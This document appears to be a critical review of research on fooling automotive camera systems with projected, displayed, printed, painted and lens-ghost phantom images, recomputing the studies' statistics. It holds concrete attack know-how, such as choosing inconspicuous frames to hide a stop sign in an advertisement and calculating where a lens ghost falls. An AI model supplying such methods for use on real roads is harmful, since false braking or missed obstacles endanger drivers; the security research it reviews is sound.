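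The robot steers with a single neural network. The robot's camera records 30 frames a second, and the software keeps only the lower half of each frame, which contains the road. The network converts this image into the coordinates of a point for the robot to aim for. A simple controller turns the horizontal coordinate into a steering command, so an error in the network's output affects the steering almost directly.

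Each run lasted 13 seconds. The robot drove normally for 5 seconds, and then the attack was active for 8. For the phantom attack, the researchers placed a projector at the point on the track the robot would reach after 5 seconds, to project false lane lines onto the surface until the end of the run. They ran 10 trials of each attack, as well as runs with no attack.

The study defines steering deviation as the absolute difference between the steering value in an attacked frame and the average in the unattacked experiment. The computed perturbations are changes to the image that mislead the network, found in one or ten steps.

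| Condition | Mean steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – | – |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| One-step perturbation | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Ten-step perturbation | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Noise added to the camera image | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Camera image replaced | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
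| Steering command altered | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Processing delayed | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |

The projected lines produced about 15 times as much deviation as occurred in the runs without an attack. They had almost the same effect as the one-step perturbation, which, unlike the projection, requires complete knowledge of the network and access to the robot's software. Altering the steering command produced the largest average deviation, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.708, almost as large as the average.

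The uncertainty for the phantom attack is probably larger than the study reports. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from 0.226 to 0.322, but with a standard deviation of 0.125 over 10 trials, the study's stated method gives about 0.185 to 0.363, nearly twice as wide. Even the lower end of the wider interval is far above the unattacked average, so the conclusion that the robot steered differently still holds.

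A perturbation computed on the robot uses so much processing power that a monitor could detect it, but a projected line is part of the scene and adds no processing work. The light probably did not cause the small improvements in processing time and frame rate, which may be ordinary variation within a run. According to the study, each type of attack leaves a recognisable pattern. However, projected lines and altered steering commands both change the steering while leaving the timing almost normal, and the results for altered commands vary so much that these measurements alone may not distinguish the two.

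The study also does not measure how far the robot moved from its path or whether it left its lane. Its steering values cannot be converted into degrees, so a deviation of 0.274 cannot be compared with the Tesla crossing a yellow line. The study does not give the length of the projected pattern either. At 1 to 2 metres per second, the robot could cover 8 to 16 metres during the 8-second attack, so it may have passed the false lines well before the attack ended.

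The robot's design makes it easy to fool. Its network always returns a point to steer toward and cannot report that the lines look wrong. The robot has no radar, map or driver. Cropping the image removes everything above the road, including scenery that might show where the lane goes. A production car may track lines over many frames and limit how far the wheel can turn at a given speed, so one misleading frame has less influence.

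Speed also matters, because a pattern 10 metres long stays in front of a robot moving at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, but a car at 30 metres per second crosses it in a third of a second. The sideways acceleration needed to follow a bend is v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the bend's radius, so a car at 30 metres per second needs 400 times the radius that a robot at 1.5 metres per second needs for the same acceleration. A false turn that the robot can follow would be far too sharp for the car. The study found that above 3 metres per second, even the robot's normal steering became so unstable that the effects of attacks were harder to distinguish.

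## A stop sign shown for half a second in a billboard advertisement

The pedestrian and lane lines projected in front of the Tesla were visible for longer than a split second. To try a briefer image, the Ben-Gurion group first had to measure how long a sign must be shown for the car's cameras to detect it, which it did with a set of short videos. It then developed a way of hiding a stop sign in an advertisement and drove a Tesla towards a television playing the altered version.

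### Twenty-four videos

The researchers projected a stop sign onto a white screen 2 metres in front of a Tesla Model X. Their projector showed 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. The sign appeared for one frame of every second in the first video, two consecutive frames in the second, and so on up to all 24 frames in the 24th.

The sign's timing also varied. In the first video, it appeared in frame 1 of the first second, frame 2 of the next, and so on through all 24 frames. This accounted for the possibility that a phantom on a real road could appear at any moment.

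A sign lasting k frames can start at 25 − k positions within a second, so each video contains 25 − k trials and the whole set contains 300. For each duration, the group plotted the number of detections divided by the number of appearances.

The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, the length of ten frames. The WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University rounds this to 0.42 seconds and says a sign shown for that long would "reliably" trick the car. The group attributes the result to the need for such systems to respond quickly and accurately to road signs, which would explain a short threshold but not why it is 416 milliseconds rather than 200 or 800.

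The 100% success rate for the ten-frame video comes from only 15 trials. If the true success rate were 82%, 15 successes in a row would occur about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 82%. A true failure rate of one in six would still be compatible with the result. The bound is lower for longer displays because those videos contain fewer trials.

| Consecutive frames | Display time (ms) | Trials | Lower bound if all succeed |
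|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 | 15 | 82% |
| 12 | 500 | 13 | 79% |
| 18 | 750 | 7 | 65% |
| 24 | 1,000 | 1 | 5% |

Pooling the videos with ten or more frames gives 120 trials, and if all of them succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate rises to 97.5%. But this bound applies to the average over all those durations, and the rate at exactly ten frames could be lower because longer displays are presumably easier to detect. Playing the ten-frame video ten times would have tested that rate more directly, since 150 successes out of 150 would put its lower bound at 98%.

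These calculations also assume that the trials are independent, which they may not be. Each new sign starts just over a second after the previous one. In the research simulator described earlier, the tracker keeps a stop sign for two seconds after it disappears. If the Tesla's software did something similar, a detected sign could still be on the dashboard when the next one appeared, so a miss could look like a detection.

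The setting also made detection easier. At 2 metres, even a small picture fills many of the camera's pixels, and a sign 30 cm across looks as large as a 75 cm sign at 5 metres. The picture also stayed still against a plain white screen. On a road, the camera would see the sign from farther away, at a changing angle and among other objects, and might need longer to detect it.

### How a threshold arises

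A camera and a projector are not synchronized, so the number of frames that capture a brief image depends partly on chance. For example, the simulator's software is set to process a frame every 50 milliseconds and to start a record only after finding a stop sign in four frames. An image lasting 200 milliseconds always covers four frames, and one lasting less than 150 never does. An image lasting 175 milliseconds covers four frames half the time and three the other half.

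Missed detections make the success rate rise even more gradually with the image's duration. If the detector finds the sign in 80% of frames and its misses are independent, an image that covers exactly four frames succeeds only 41% of the time, because the detector has to find the sign in all four. An image that covers eight frames, about 400 milliseconds, succeeds 99% of the time.

A system that needs only four detections could therefore have a threshold for near-certain success close to the Tesla's 416 milliseconds, yet sometimes accept an image shown for half that time. The Tesla's camera rate and rules may be quite different from the simulator's, but the example shows why 416 milliseconds, the duration above which the group saw no failures, should not be read as the shortest display that can fool the car. An attacker content with occasional success might use a shorter one.

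### Shorter displays for the Mobileye unit

The Mobileye 630 PRO needed much less time. Nassi and colleagues found in their 2019 study that 100 milliseconds was enough and shorter projections failed. They describe only "a few experiments" and give no number of trials, so this figure is less certain than the one for the Tesla.

The researchers suggest that the camera's frame rate probably determined the shortest image the unit could detect. This explanation works if the camera records about ten frames a second, because a shorter image could fall between two frames. A camera recording 20 frames a second would catch any image lasting 50 milliseconds in at least one frame. If the unit's camera is that fast, a better explanation is that the unit requires the sign to appear in more than one frame.

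By 2020 the group was using 125 milliseconds. The summary reprinted by Paganini shows phantoms lasting this long in an advertisement and in a projection from a drone, and the WIRED article says an eighth of a second would fool the unit. The change from 100 to 125 milliseconds may be due more to the equipment than to the Mobileye. At 24 frames a second, two frames last 83 milliseconds and three last 125, so a projector running at that rate cannot show an image for exactly 100. A threshold anywhere between 83 and 100 milliseconds would fit both results.

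*Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* (Moiseev, 2021), an article for the security company Kaspersky, converts the times into distances. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in the 125 milliseconds that the Mobileye needs and almost 7 metres in the Tesla's 400. (The 400 is presumably 416 rounded down, because the videos could not show a sign for exactly 400 milliseconds.) Moiseev says that self-driving cars have such thresholds to reduce false detections from, for example, dirt on a lens. A few extra metres are little compared with the car's braking distance, although a longer wait would also delay the response to real signs.

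The Tesla and Mobileye figures measure different things, so they don't show that the Tesla is more than three times as hard to fool. The Tesla figure is the time beyond which detection never failed, while the Mobileye figure is the shortest time that worked at all. The Tesla was also tested with a stop sign and the Mobileye with speed-limit signs.

### Choosing where and when to hide the sign

Once the group knew the display time, it still had to make the sign inconspicuous. A 20-second advertisement at 24 frames a second has 480 frames, and the sign could go almost anywhere in any of them, so the group wrote an algorithm to choose the frames and position. According to the WIRED article, the algorithm identifies key blocks of pixels so that the phantom can be placed in "uninteresting" portions of the picture. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*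 (2023), a patent application for a phantom detector, says the method places the sign in a block that a driver would notice less, for the minimum number of frames the camera requires.

The attacker first uses tests on the target system to decide how many consecutive frames will show the sign. The algorithm then rates how much each block of the picture would attract a viewer's attention. It looks for a block that stays uninteresting for that many frames in a row, because a block is of little use if a face or a product moves into it two frames later.

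The conference version of *Phantom of the ADAS* cites SURF, a standard method from 2006 for finding distinctive points in an image, such as corners and blobs. Counting these points is one natural way to rate a block, since a patch of plain sky has few and a line of text has many. If n_i(b) is the number of distinctive points in block b of frame i, a simple search would calculate

S(b, t) = n_t(b) + n_{t+1}(b) + … + n_{t+k−1}(b)

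for every block and every starting frame t, and choose the lowest total. Suppose a block has 4, 1, 0, 1 and 6 points in five successive frames, and the sign has to last three frames. The totals for the three possible starts are 5, 2 and 7, so the sign would start in the second frame. This formula illustrates the principle and is not necessarily the group's own scoring rule.

Any such method relies on the assumption that viewers do not look where the picture has little detail. But detail is only a rough guide to attention. For example, viewers tend to look at faces even when the background contains more corners and edges.

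The algorithm also rates the advertisement before the sign is added, so it does not account for the attention the sign itself draws. A red octagon with white letters is designed to stand out, a plain background makes it stand out more, and its sudden appearance and disappearance add flicker. The block the algorithm rates least likely to draw attention could therefore become the most conspicuous part of the screen for half a second. A busy block would hide the sign better from people, but it might also hide it from the detector.

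The algorithm also assumes that the viewer is watching the advertisement. A driver mostly watches the road and sees a billboard from the corner of the eye, where text is hard to read but flicker is quite easy to notice. For that driver, it may hardly matter which parts of the advertisement are interesting.

### Whether drivers fail to notice

The group reports no experiment in which it asked drivers what they had seen, so Mirsky's statement that the driver won't notice is a prediction. The summary in Paganini invites readers to "try to spot" the phantoms lasting 125 milliseconds, but nobody counted how many did. Those readers know that something is hidden and can give the screen their full attention, so they should find the sign more often than a driver would.

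The patent application gives a tenth of a second as an example of a time too short for a driver to notice. Even if that is right, it supports the claim only for the Mobileye. The Tesla needed more than four times as long for reliable detection, and the advertisement in the road test showed its stop sign for half a second.

In half a second, a driver who happened to be looking near the billboard would have time to see the stop sign and perhaps look straight at it. People can perceive a conspicuous object, one that differs from its surroundings in colour, orientation or movement, within 25 to 50 milliseconds. They need roughly another 200 milliseconds to begin moving their eyes towards it.

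A driver may see the sign without noticing it. People concentrating on a task can miss obvious events, and a driver watching the car ahead has no reason to study an advertisement. Some drivers would probably miss the sign and others would notice it, depending on the billboard, the traffic and how much attention they are paying. An experiment could measure how many notice it.

A study of whether drivers notice the sign might put them in a simulator, show half of them the altered advertisement and the other half the original, and then ask what they saw. The group shown the original is necessary because some people will report a sign that was never there. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of drivers notice the sign would require at least 59 drivers to watch the altered version and none of them to notice it, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

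*Billboard in Focus* (2026) presents a system that finds billboards in a single image from the road and estimates how long drivers look at them, sorting the results into levels of attention. It builds on an earlier method that used videos from drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses. Such measurements could not show by themselves whether a driver noticed a brief change on a billboard, because people can look at a screen without taking in its contents and can notice a flash without looking at it.

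The driver's failure to notice the sign may also matter less than the group implies if the car brakes by itself, because the car reacts either way. A driver who did see the sign might understand the braking sooner and press the accelerator, or at least report the billboard afterwards. A brief phantom could help an attacker mainly by letting them repeat the attack for longer before anyone traces the cause.

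### The drive towards the television

For the road test, the group closed a road on its university campus with the security department's permission. A 42-inch television, powered by another car, stood in the middle of the road in place of a billboard. The researchers had downloaded a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, chosen at random, and inserted a stop sign in its upper left corner for 500 milliseconds.

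The researchers engaged Autopilot at the beginning of the road in a Tesla Model X with hardware 3, the newest version at the time. As the car approached the television, a stop sign appeared on its dashboard and the car stopped in the middle of the road. According to the abstract of the conference paper, *Phantom of the ADAS*, phantom signs in an advertisement also made the Mobileye 630 issue false notifications.

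The Tesla stopped in this test, whereas it slowed by only 4 mph for the projected pedestrian. The car's software acted on the sign even though the sign appeared in a moving advertisement, among other pictures, on a screen with an obvious frame. A person would take all of these as reasons to ignore the sign.

The exact time the sign was visible is uncertain. In the 2021 demonstration paper, Nassi and colleagues say they embedded it in nine consecutive frames lasting 500 milliseconds. That would require 18 frames a second, an unusual rate for a video. Nine frames last 375 milliseconds at 24 frames a second and 300 at 30. Either one of the reported numbers is wrong or the video ran slowly. If the true time was 375 milliseconds, the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for less than the 416-millisecond threshold. This is quite possible, because shorter displays could also have succeeded some of the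 time.

As with the drone test, the paper describes one success and does not give the number of attempts.

The car may have stopped for the television itself, since a driver-assistance system has good reason to stop for a solid object in the middle of the road. The stop sign on the dashboard is evidence that the car detected the phantom, and because the car stopped straight afterwards, the phantom is the likely cause. However, Nassi and colleagues do not describe a drive towards the same television playing the original advertisement. If the car had stopped at the same place on that drive, the television would have been the better explanation, whereas driving on until it was much closer, or until the driver took over, would have made the role of the stop sign clear.

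The result also depends on the car's stop-sign function. A Tesla without it might have shown the sign on the dashboard and kept going.

### From a television to a billboard

The WIRED article reports that the researchers think the technique could easily be adapted to a digital billboard on a highway. They did not try it on one and had no intention of hacking one. *Phantom of the ADAS* cites a 2019 news story about men who broke into an electronic billboard to play pornography, so gaining access to a billboard is plausible. Those men visibly replaced what was on the screen, whereas an attacker using a split-second phantom would need to alter a scheduled advertisement without the operator noticing. The group's experiment provides no evidence about how hard this is.

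Many roadside screens also show still pictures that change every few seconds, because regulators often restrict moving images beside roads. In a still picture, the algorithm can choose only where to place the sign, and a sign flashed there is likely to be more noticeable than one in a moving advertisement.

Size is less of an obstacle. A 42-inch screen is about 52 cm high, so a sign a third as high is 17 cm across. From 5 metres away, it looks as large as a 60 cm road sign at about 18 metres. On a billboard 4.3 metres high, a sign in the same proportion is about 1.4 metres across, and from 40 metres away it looks as large as a 60 cm sign at 17 metres. Software that uses the standard size of a sign to work out how far away it is would estimate almost the same distance in both cases.

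The larger change is in position, because the television stood directly in the Tesla's path, whereas a billboard stands beside the road and often well above it. A billboard 15 metres to the side is about 21 degrees off the car's direction of travel when it is 40 metres ahead and 37 degrees off when it is 20 metres ahead, so the sign moves towards the edge of the camera's view as it grows large enough to read. The car must also determine whether a sign applies to its own lane, since it regularly passes stop signs that face side streets. A rule to ignore signs far from the road would reject many billboards, and a test with a screen in the middle of the road cannot show whether the Tesla had such a rule.

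The faster a car is travelling, the less time it has to detect the sign. Suppose a car can read the billboard between 60 and 25 metres away. At 60 km/h it covers that stretch in 2.1 seconds. If the altered advertisement plays once every two minutes, about 1 car in 75 will be within range for the whole half-second that the sign is shown. To stop a particular car, an attacker would have to trigger the sign at the right moment, which requires live control of the screen and a view of the road. Disrupting traffic in general doesn't require that timing, because if 1,000 susceptible cars pass each hour, about 13 of them will be in range for the whole sign.

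The closed road also had no traffic behind the Tesla, although a rear-end collision is the most obvious danger of an unexpected stop. The risk depends on how hard the car brakes, but Nassi and colleagues say only that the stop was sudden. For example, two cars might be travelling at 50 km/h, with a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes equally hard, the following driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, as in the simulator, about 7 metres is enough. Many drivers leave less than 21 metres in town, but few leave less than 7.

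## Printed and painted images that driver-assistance systems take for real

The projected signs and the stop sign in the television advertisement were made with light from a projector or screen, and some of them flashed. The camera systems might therefore have reacted to some feature of these displays, such as unusual brightness or a sudden appearance. A printed picture has neither property, so a system that treats one as real has failed to detect that the picture is flat or that the object is in an unlikely place.

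Print also avoids the projector's main weakness. Ambient light falls equally on the bright and dark parts of a printed picture, so the contrast depends only on how much light each part reflects. If white paper reflects 80% of the light and black ink 5%, the contrast in ambient light A is

C = (0.80 × A) / (0.05 × A) = 16

at noon or at dusk. The projected sign in the earlier example had a contrast of only 1.02 at 5,000 lux.

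### A lottery number read as a speed limit

*bAdvertisement* describes tests, run before anything was printed, of two cues a person might use to reject a false sign: its colour and its surroundings. The researchers made a faint sign by slightly lowering the green component of a grey background, and a version of Faster R-CNN, a research detector, still classified it as a traffic sign. The Mobileye 630 PRO accepted every recoloured sign they projected, as it had in 2019. An attacker can therefore match a sign to an advertisement's colours.

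To test whether a Mobileye unit takes context into account, researchers projected signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The unit read the signs as real, although they had no post or plate and the surface was uneven. The researchers conclude that the unit ignores context, but the test shows only that this one unusual surface did not prevent detection. The unit could still use other context, such as a sign's position relative to the road.

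For the printed attack, the researchers chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers already looked like speed-limit signs. They changed a 35 to a 30, since the Mobileye unit does not recognise a 35 km/h limit, and fixed the print to a car to imitate an advertisement on the back of a bus. The Renault with the unit followed that car around a closed car park. The unit displayed a limit of 30 km/h in one demonstration and 50 km/h in another.

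The 50 was in the original advertisement, so that false reading required no tampering. This suggests that an attacker who wants a particular limit would have to remove competing numbers. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but *bAdvertisement* gives no success rate, number of attempts or detection distance for either, so the attack's reliability is unknown.

The researchers call the change unobservable to humans, but they did not test this with drivers or printing staff. Drivers would probably miss it, since a 30 is as ordinary as a 35 among lottery numbers. The lottery company might notice, because the advertisement now shows a wrong winning number.

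### Advertisements that fool cars by accident

Ordinary advertising has caused similar errors on public roads. In April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman found that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard about stopping for school buses, with a stop sign printed on it. His video shows the car slowing from 35 mph to a full stop with Autopilot on, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. The billboard was unlit and also showed an enormous policeman, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*.

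The television test left open whether a car would also stop for an image beside the road, because the television stood in the middle of it. Weedman's billboard helps answer this, since it stood beside the road and the car still stopped. The repeated braking makes a random fault unlikely. A false stop sign in the car's map could also make it brake at the same spot each time, but covering the billboard for one drive could have ruled that out.

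Jalopnik's writer also describes fooling a Mazda's sign recognition with a misspelled sign made with markers, so the problem is not confined to Tesla. He warns that a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might miss a real sign standing in front of one. Similarly, a car that ignored every sign on a vehicle would reject both the lottery advertisement and a real sign on the back of a roadworks lorry.

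In September 2020, a video showed a Tesla in Sydney mistaking a radio presenter's picture on the back of a bus for a pedestrian, according to B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian*. The presenter said on air that the cars brake for him. *bAdvertisement* argues that a picture of a person on a bus makes little difference, because the car would slow for either the person or the bus.

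That holds for a bus directly ahead but not for one in the next lane, which a car can normally pass. John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government, has described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for life-size pictures of actors on the side of a bus. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* attributes the story to The Telegraph. The headline of Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names the robotaxi company Waymo, but according to the article itself, McDermid named no company and gave no date. The account is plausible but too vague to be evidence against any particular system.

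### A car painted on the road

A camera is harder to fool with a picture lying on the road than with one on a billboard, because it views the road at a shallow angle. *PHANTOM*, the 2025 study of anamorphic pictures, tested images of cars stretched to look upright from one position, which it calls the "sweet spot".

The geometry follows from similar triangles. Imagine an upright picture of height h and width w, standing at distance d from a camera of height H. A line from the camera over the top of the picture meets the road some way beyond it. Painting the picture on the road between its base and that point makes it fill the same part of the camera's view. The length L of the painting and the width W of its far edge are

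L = d × h / (H − h)

W = w × H / (H − h)

If the camera is 1.4 metres high and the picture should appear 0.5 metres high and 0.6 metres wide from 8 metres away, the painting must be 4.4 metres long and 0.93 metres wide at its far edge. To appear 1 metre high, it must be 20 metres long. The picture cannot appear 1.4 metres high or more, because the line from the camera over the top of the picture would never meet a level road. A full-sized car is usually taller than that, so the illusion has to look like a smaller car nearby or a full-sized one farther off.

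The proportions look right only from the intended distance. At 16 metres, the painting in the example looks 39% too short for its width, and at 4 metres it looks 47% too tall. A detector can still recognise a somewhat distorted image, so the illusion works over a range of distances and fails outside it.

The researchers used YOLOv2, an older detector, to choose each picture's dimensions, then tested the pictures on four other detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied the weather, the lighting and the car's speed, from 20 to 50 mph, and took 25 measurements per metre of distance. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the false car with a score above 80%. The table gives the average success between 3 and 9 metres and the distance at which success first peaked as the car approached. The researchers call the average an AUC, but it is unrelated to the AUC used for phantom detectors.

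| Condition or detector | Average success, 3–9 m | Peak begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 71% | 8 m |
| Cloudy | 71% | 8 m |
| Rainy | 56% | 7 m |
| Evening | 62% | 7 m |
| Night | 63% | 7 m |
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 8 m |
| YOLOv5 | 52% | 7 m |
| SSD | 54% | 7 m |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 6 m |

The success rate of over 90% applies to the best distances and conditions. RetinaNet's normal detection accuracy was only 65–75%, so it would often fall short of the 80% requirement even with a real car. Its low figure therefore does not show that it resists the illusion.

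The study also found that YOLOv5 responded mainly to the wheels and rear edges in the picture. Its internal responses to the original and stretched pictures had a correlation of about 0.97. These results support the view that the detector recognises familiar parts of a car without checking that they form a solid object.

The short range limits what the illusion can do to a moving car. At 30 to 40 mph, a car covers 8 metres in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The researchers argue that this short warning forces hard braking and risks a rear-end collision, but in CARLA they measured detection, not braking. If a car needed four frames at 20 frames a second to confirm the object and then braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would slow from 30 mph to about 22 before reaching the picture. From 50 mph it would slow only to about 47. The greater danger might be that the tracker keeps the false car in memory,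 so the real car goes on braking after it has driven over the picture.

A separate traffic simulation assumed that the deceived car would brake and broadcast emergency warnings to nearby cars. With 60 vehicles, these messages raised the peak age of safety information from 170 to 287 milliseconds. Because the simulation assumed the false alarm, it provides no further evidence that the picture would cause one.

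*PHANTOM* also says that people would take the picture for ordinary road markings, but it does not include a survey of what people saw. A pedestrian at the roadside might take it for markings, but a driver sits close to the camera and would see nearly the same illusion.

The CARLA simulator can repeat a drive exactly while changing only the rain or the speed. However, the simulated picture stays flat and correctly coloured, whereas tyres and dirt would wear a real one, and real wet asphalt can reflect glare that the simulator may not reproduce. The 25 measurements at each distance also repeat the same simulated scene, so they provide little information about variation between roads. The activation range of 7 to 8 metres applies to these pictures, detectors and camera settings, and could differ on a real road.

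### A wall painted as open road

A picture of open road painted on a wall hides the wall from a driver-assistance system, and the danger is that the car fails to stop. The usual attack, by contrast, makes a car brake for an object that does not exist. Under the broad definition used earlier, the painted wall is an alteration attack.

In *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, Rober (2025) drove a Tesla Model Y towards a foam wall painted to match the road and sky behind it. The Tesla hit the wall at about 40 mph, according to Gizmodo. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that a Lexus with LiDAR stopped. The paint does not change the distance that LiDAR measures.

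Critics questioned whether Autopilot was on and objected to the use of several takes. They also pointed out that the LiDAR company Luminar had supplied the Lexus and promoted the video, though Rober says Luminar paid nothing. According to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, the uncut footage shows that Autopilot was on during the approach and switched off a fraction of a second before impact, and that automatic emergency braking did not act.

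Rober said Autopilot switched off 17 frames before impact and that his feet were off the pedals, according to NDTV. At 40 mph, the car would have been about 10 metres from the wall if the video ran at 30 frames a second, or 5 metres at 60. Stopping from that speed takes about 20 metres even with hard braking. The car may have detected the wall too late, but the footage cannot show why Autopilot switched off.

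Others objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes how Kyle Paul repeated the test with FSD engaged. A Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD 12.5.4.2 did not detect the wall on any run, so Paul had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and FSD 13 showed the obstacle on its screen and stopped every time. But the Cybertruck runs took place in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit, and the changed light may have made the painting less convincing.

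A further test compared two cars of the same model. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* reports that testers braked a 2022 Model Y with Hardware 3 twice and then let it drive through the wall, while a 2024 Model Y with Hardware 4 stopped each time. This is better evidence that the newer system stops for this wall, but it does not show whether the sharper cameras, faster computer or different software made the difference. Tesla has since released FSD 14.3 for Hardware 4 cars, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*, so the tests used software that has been superseded.

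In principle, cameras alone can detect such a wall, because a flat picture expands differently from a real scene as the car approaches. Between 40 and 30 metres from the wall, everything painted on it grows by a third in the camera's image, while a real tree 200 metres away would grow by only 5%. The Hardware 4 cars might have used this difference, or their sharper cameras might have picked up the wall's edges or texture. Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* reports that Paul's older car detected the wall only when almost touching it, after the car's shadow had appeared on it.

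The published accounts don't mention a drive towards the same wall without the picture. Driver-assistance systems sometimes miss plain stationary obstacles too, so that comparison would have shown how much of the failure was due to the picture. The Autopian's *Watch A Tesla And A Lidar-Equipped Car* predicts that almost any car without LiDAR would have failed, but the tests included no camera-based car from another manufacturer, and many cars without LiDAR have radar as well as cameras.

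The wall is another argument against requiring a car's sensors to agree before it brakes. Under that rule, even a car with LiDAR would hit the wall if its cameras detected only open road.

### Brightness and brevity

Weedman's car stopped for a sign printed on an unlit billboard that stood there day after day, so a phantom can work without being bright or brief. A defence that looked only for glare or flicker would miss printed phantoms, though a model trained to check a sign's surroundings might still catch them.

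A brief attack can be less likely to succeed than a longer one, because the detector has fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a detector accepts a poor picture of a stop sign in only 10% of frames, its errors are independent, and the tracker needs four detections, not necessarily consecutive. At 20 frames a second, a half-second flash appears in ten frames and succeeds about 1% of the time, while a printed sign that stays in view for two seconds appears in 40 frames and succeeds about 58% of the time.

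## Images injected into the camera through lens reflections

A false sign can also form inside the camera, when light reflects between the pieces of glass in its lens. This sign appears only in the camera's image, while anyone on the road can see a projected, displayed or printed phantom, even if a driver may overlook it. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) aimed a projector at the lens rather than at a wall or road surface, and used these reflections for both creation and alteration attacks.

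### Why the attack needs a lens ghost

Projecting a yield sign straight into the lens would not change how the camera reads a stop sign. The projected light appears in the image at the projector's own position, so it covers the stop sign only if the projector stands directly between the sign and the camera, where it blocks the sign completely. Man and colleagues prove that an extra lens in front of the camera does not help. The lens magnifies the sign and the gap between the sign and the projector by the same factor, so the gap remains in the image.

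A tilted sheet of glass can combine the sign and the projected image by letting light from the sign through and reflecting light from the projector into the same camera. In a laboratory test of this setup, coarse patterns of 4 × 4 blocks caused the intended misreading in 55% of attempts. To do this on a road, someone would have to hold a sheet of glass in front of the car's camera.

Most of the light entering a camera lens passes through to the sensor, but each glass surface reflects a little of it. Some of the reflected light bounces back and forth and reaches the sensor away from the direct image of its source, where it forms a faint secondary image called a lens ghost. Photographs taken towards the sun often show a row of these ghosts as coloured polygons.

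The polygons take the shape of the aperture, the opening inside the lens that light passes through, because the ghost is badly out of focus. Light from different parts of the lens therefore lands in different parts of the ghost. The sun lights the whole lens evenly, so its ghost is a single colour. A projector's beam is made up of separate pixels, and if several fall on different parts of the lens, the ghost shows them as a pattern.

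A pair of photographs in *GhostImage* shows the effect on YOLOv3, a widely used research detector. With the projector on, a small stop sign appears in one of the ghosts, and the detector draws a box around it and labels it a stop sign. The photographs show only one example and don't come with a success rate.

### Where the ghost appears

Man and colleagues moved a torch around in front of a camera and recorded the positions of the torch and its ghosts in the image. Each ghost stayed on the line through the torch and the image centre, and the ratio of their distances from the centre stayed the same wherever the torch was. If A is the position of the light source, O the image centre and G the ghost, then

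r = AO / OG

is constant for that ghost. When r is positive, the ghost lies on the opposite side of the centre from the source, at 1/r times the distance. Subtracting that displacement from the centre gives its coordinates:

x_G = x_O − (x_A − x_O) / r

y_G = y_O − (y_A − y_O) / r

An image 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high has its centre at (640, 480). A light at (1,000, 600) is 360 pixels to the right of the centre and 120 below it. A ghost with r = 2 appears half as far from the centre, on the opposite side, at (460, 420). A lens usually produces several ghosts, each with its own ratio. A negative ratio puts the ghost on the same side as the light.

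The ratio also determines whether the light source has to be in the image. The right edge of this image is 640 pixels from the centre. With r = 2, a light 800 pixels to the right of the centre is outside the image, but its ghost is inside, 400 pixels to the left of the centre. Man and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to hide the projector's glare. This is impossible with r = 1, because the ghost is as far from the centre as the light, on the opposite side, so the image contains either both or neither.

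An attacker who wants to cover a particular sign can solve the same equations for the image point A. The attacker can then convert A into a real-world direction using a geometric model of the camera, measured on another unit of the same type.

### How much detail a ghost can hold

Only a small part of the projector's beam contributes to a given ghost. Man and colleagues put the area of this part at 0.0156 square centimetres for their main camera, which was designed for automated driving. This is a patch about 1.25 mm square at the lens, and the ghost is made up of the projector pixels that fall on it.

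If the beam is w wide and h high at distance d, the projector's throwing ratio is d/w. A high ratio means a narrow beam, which packs more pixels onto the patch. With P_O pixels in the whole beam, a patch of area S_f and a throwing ratio r_throw, the ghost contains

P_f = P_O × S_f / [(h/w) × (d / r_throw)²]

pixels. At 1 metre, a projector with 1,024 × 768 pixels and a throwing ratio of 20 produces a beam 5 cm wide and 3.75 cm high. Its area is 18.75 square centimetres, so

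P_f = 786,432 × 0.0156 / 18.75 ≈ 654

which is a grid of about 26 × 26. Man and colleagues report 32 × 32. They also report 9 × 9 for a throwing ratio of 7.2, which agrees with the formula, and scaling that result up to a ratio of 20 gives 25 × 25. The figure of 32 may be a rounding to a convenient power of two.

The difference matters more at longer distances. Doubling the distance doubles the beam's width, so the number of pixels along each side of the ghost should halve, but the tested grids halve with every additional metre.

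| Distance (m) | Grid from the formula | Grid tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 × 26 | 32 × 32 |
| 2 | 13 × 13 | 16 × 16 |
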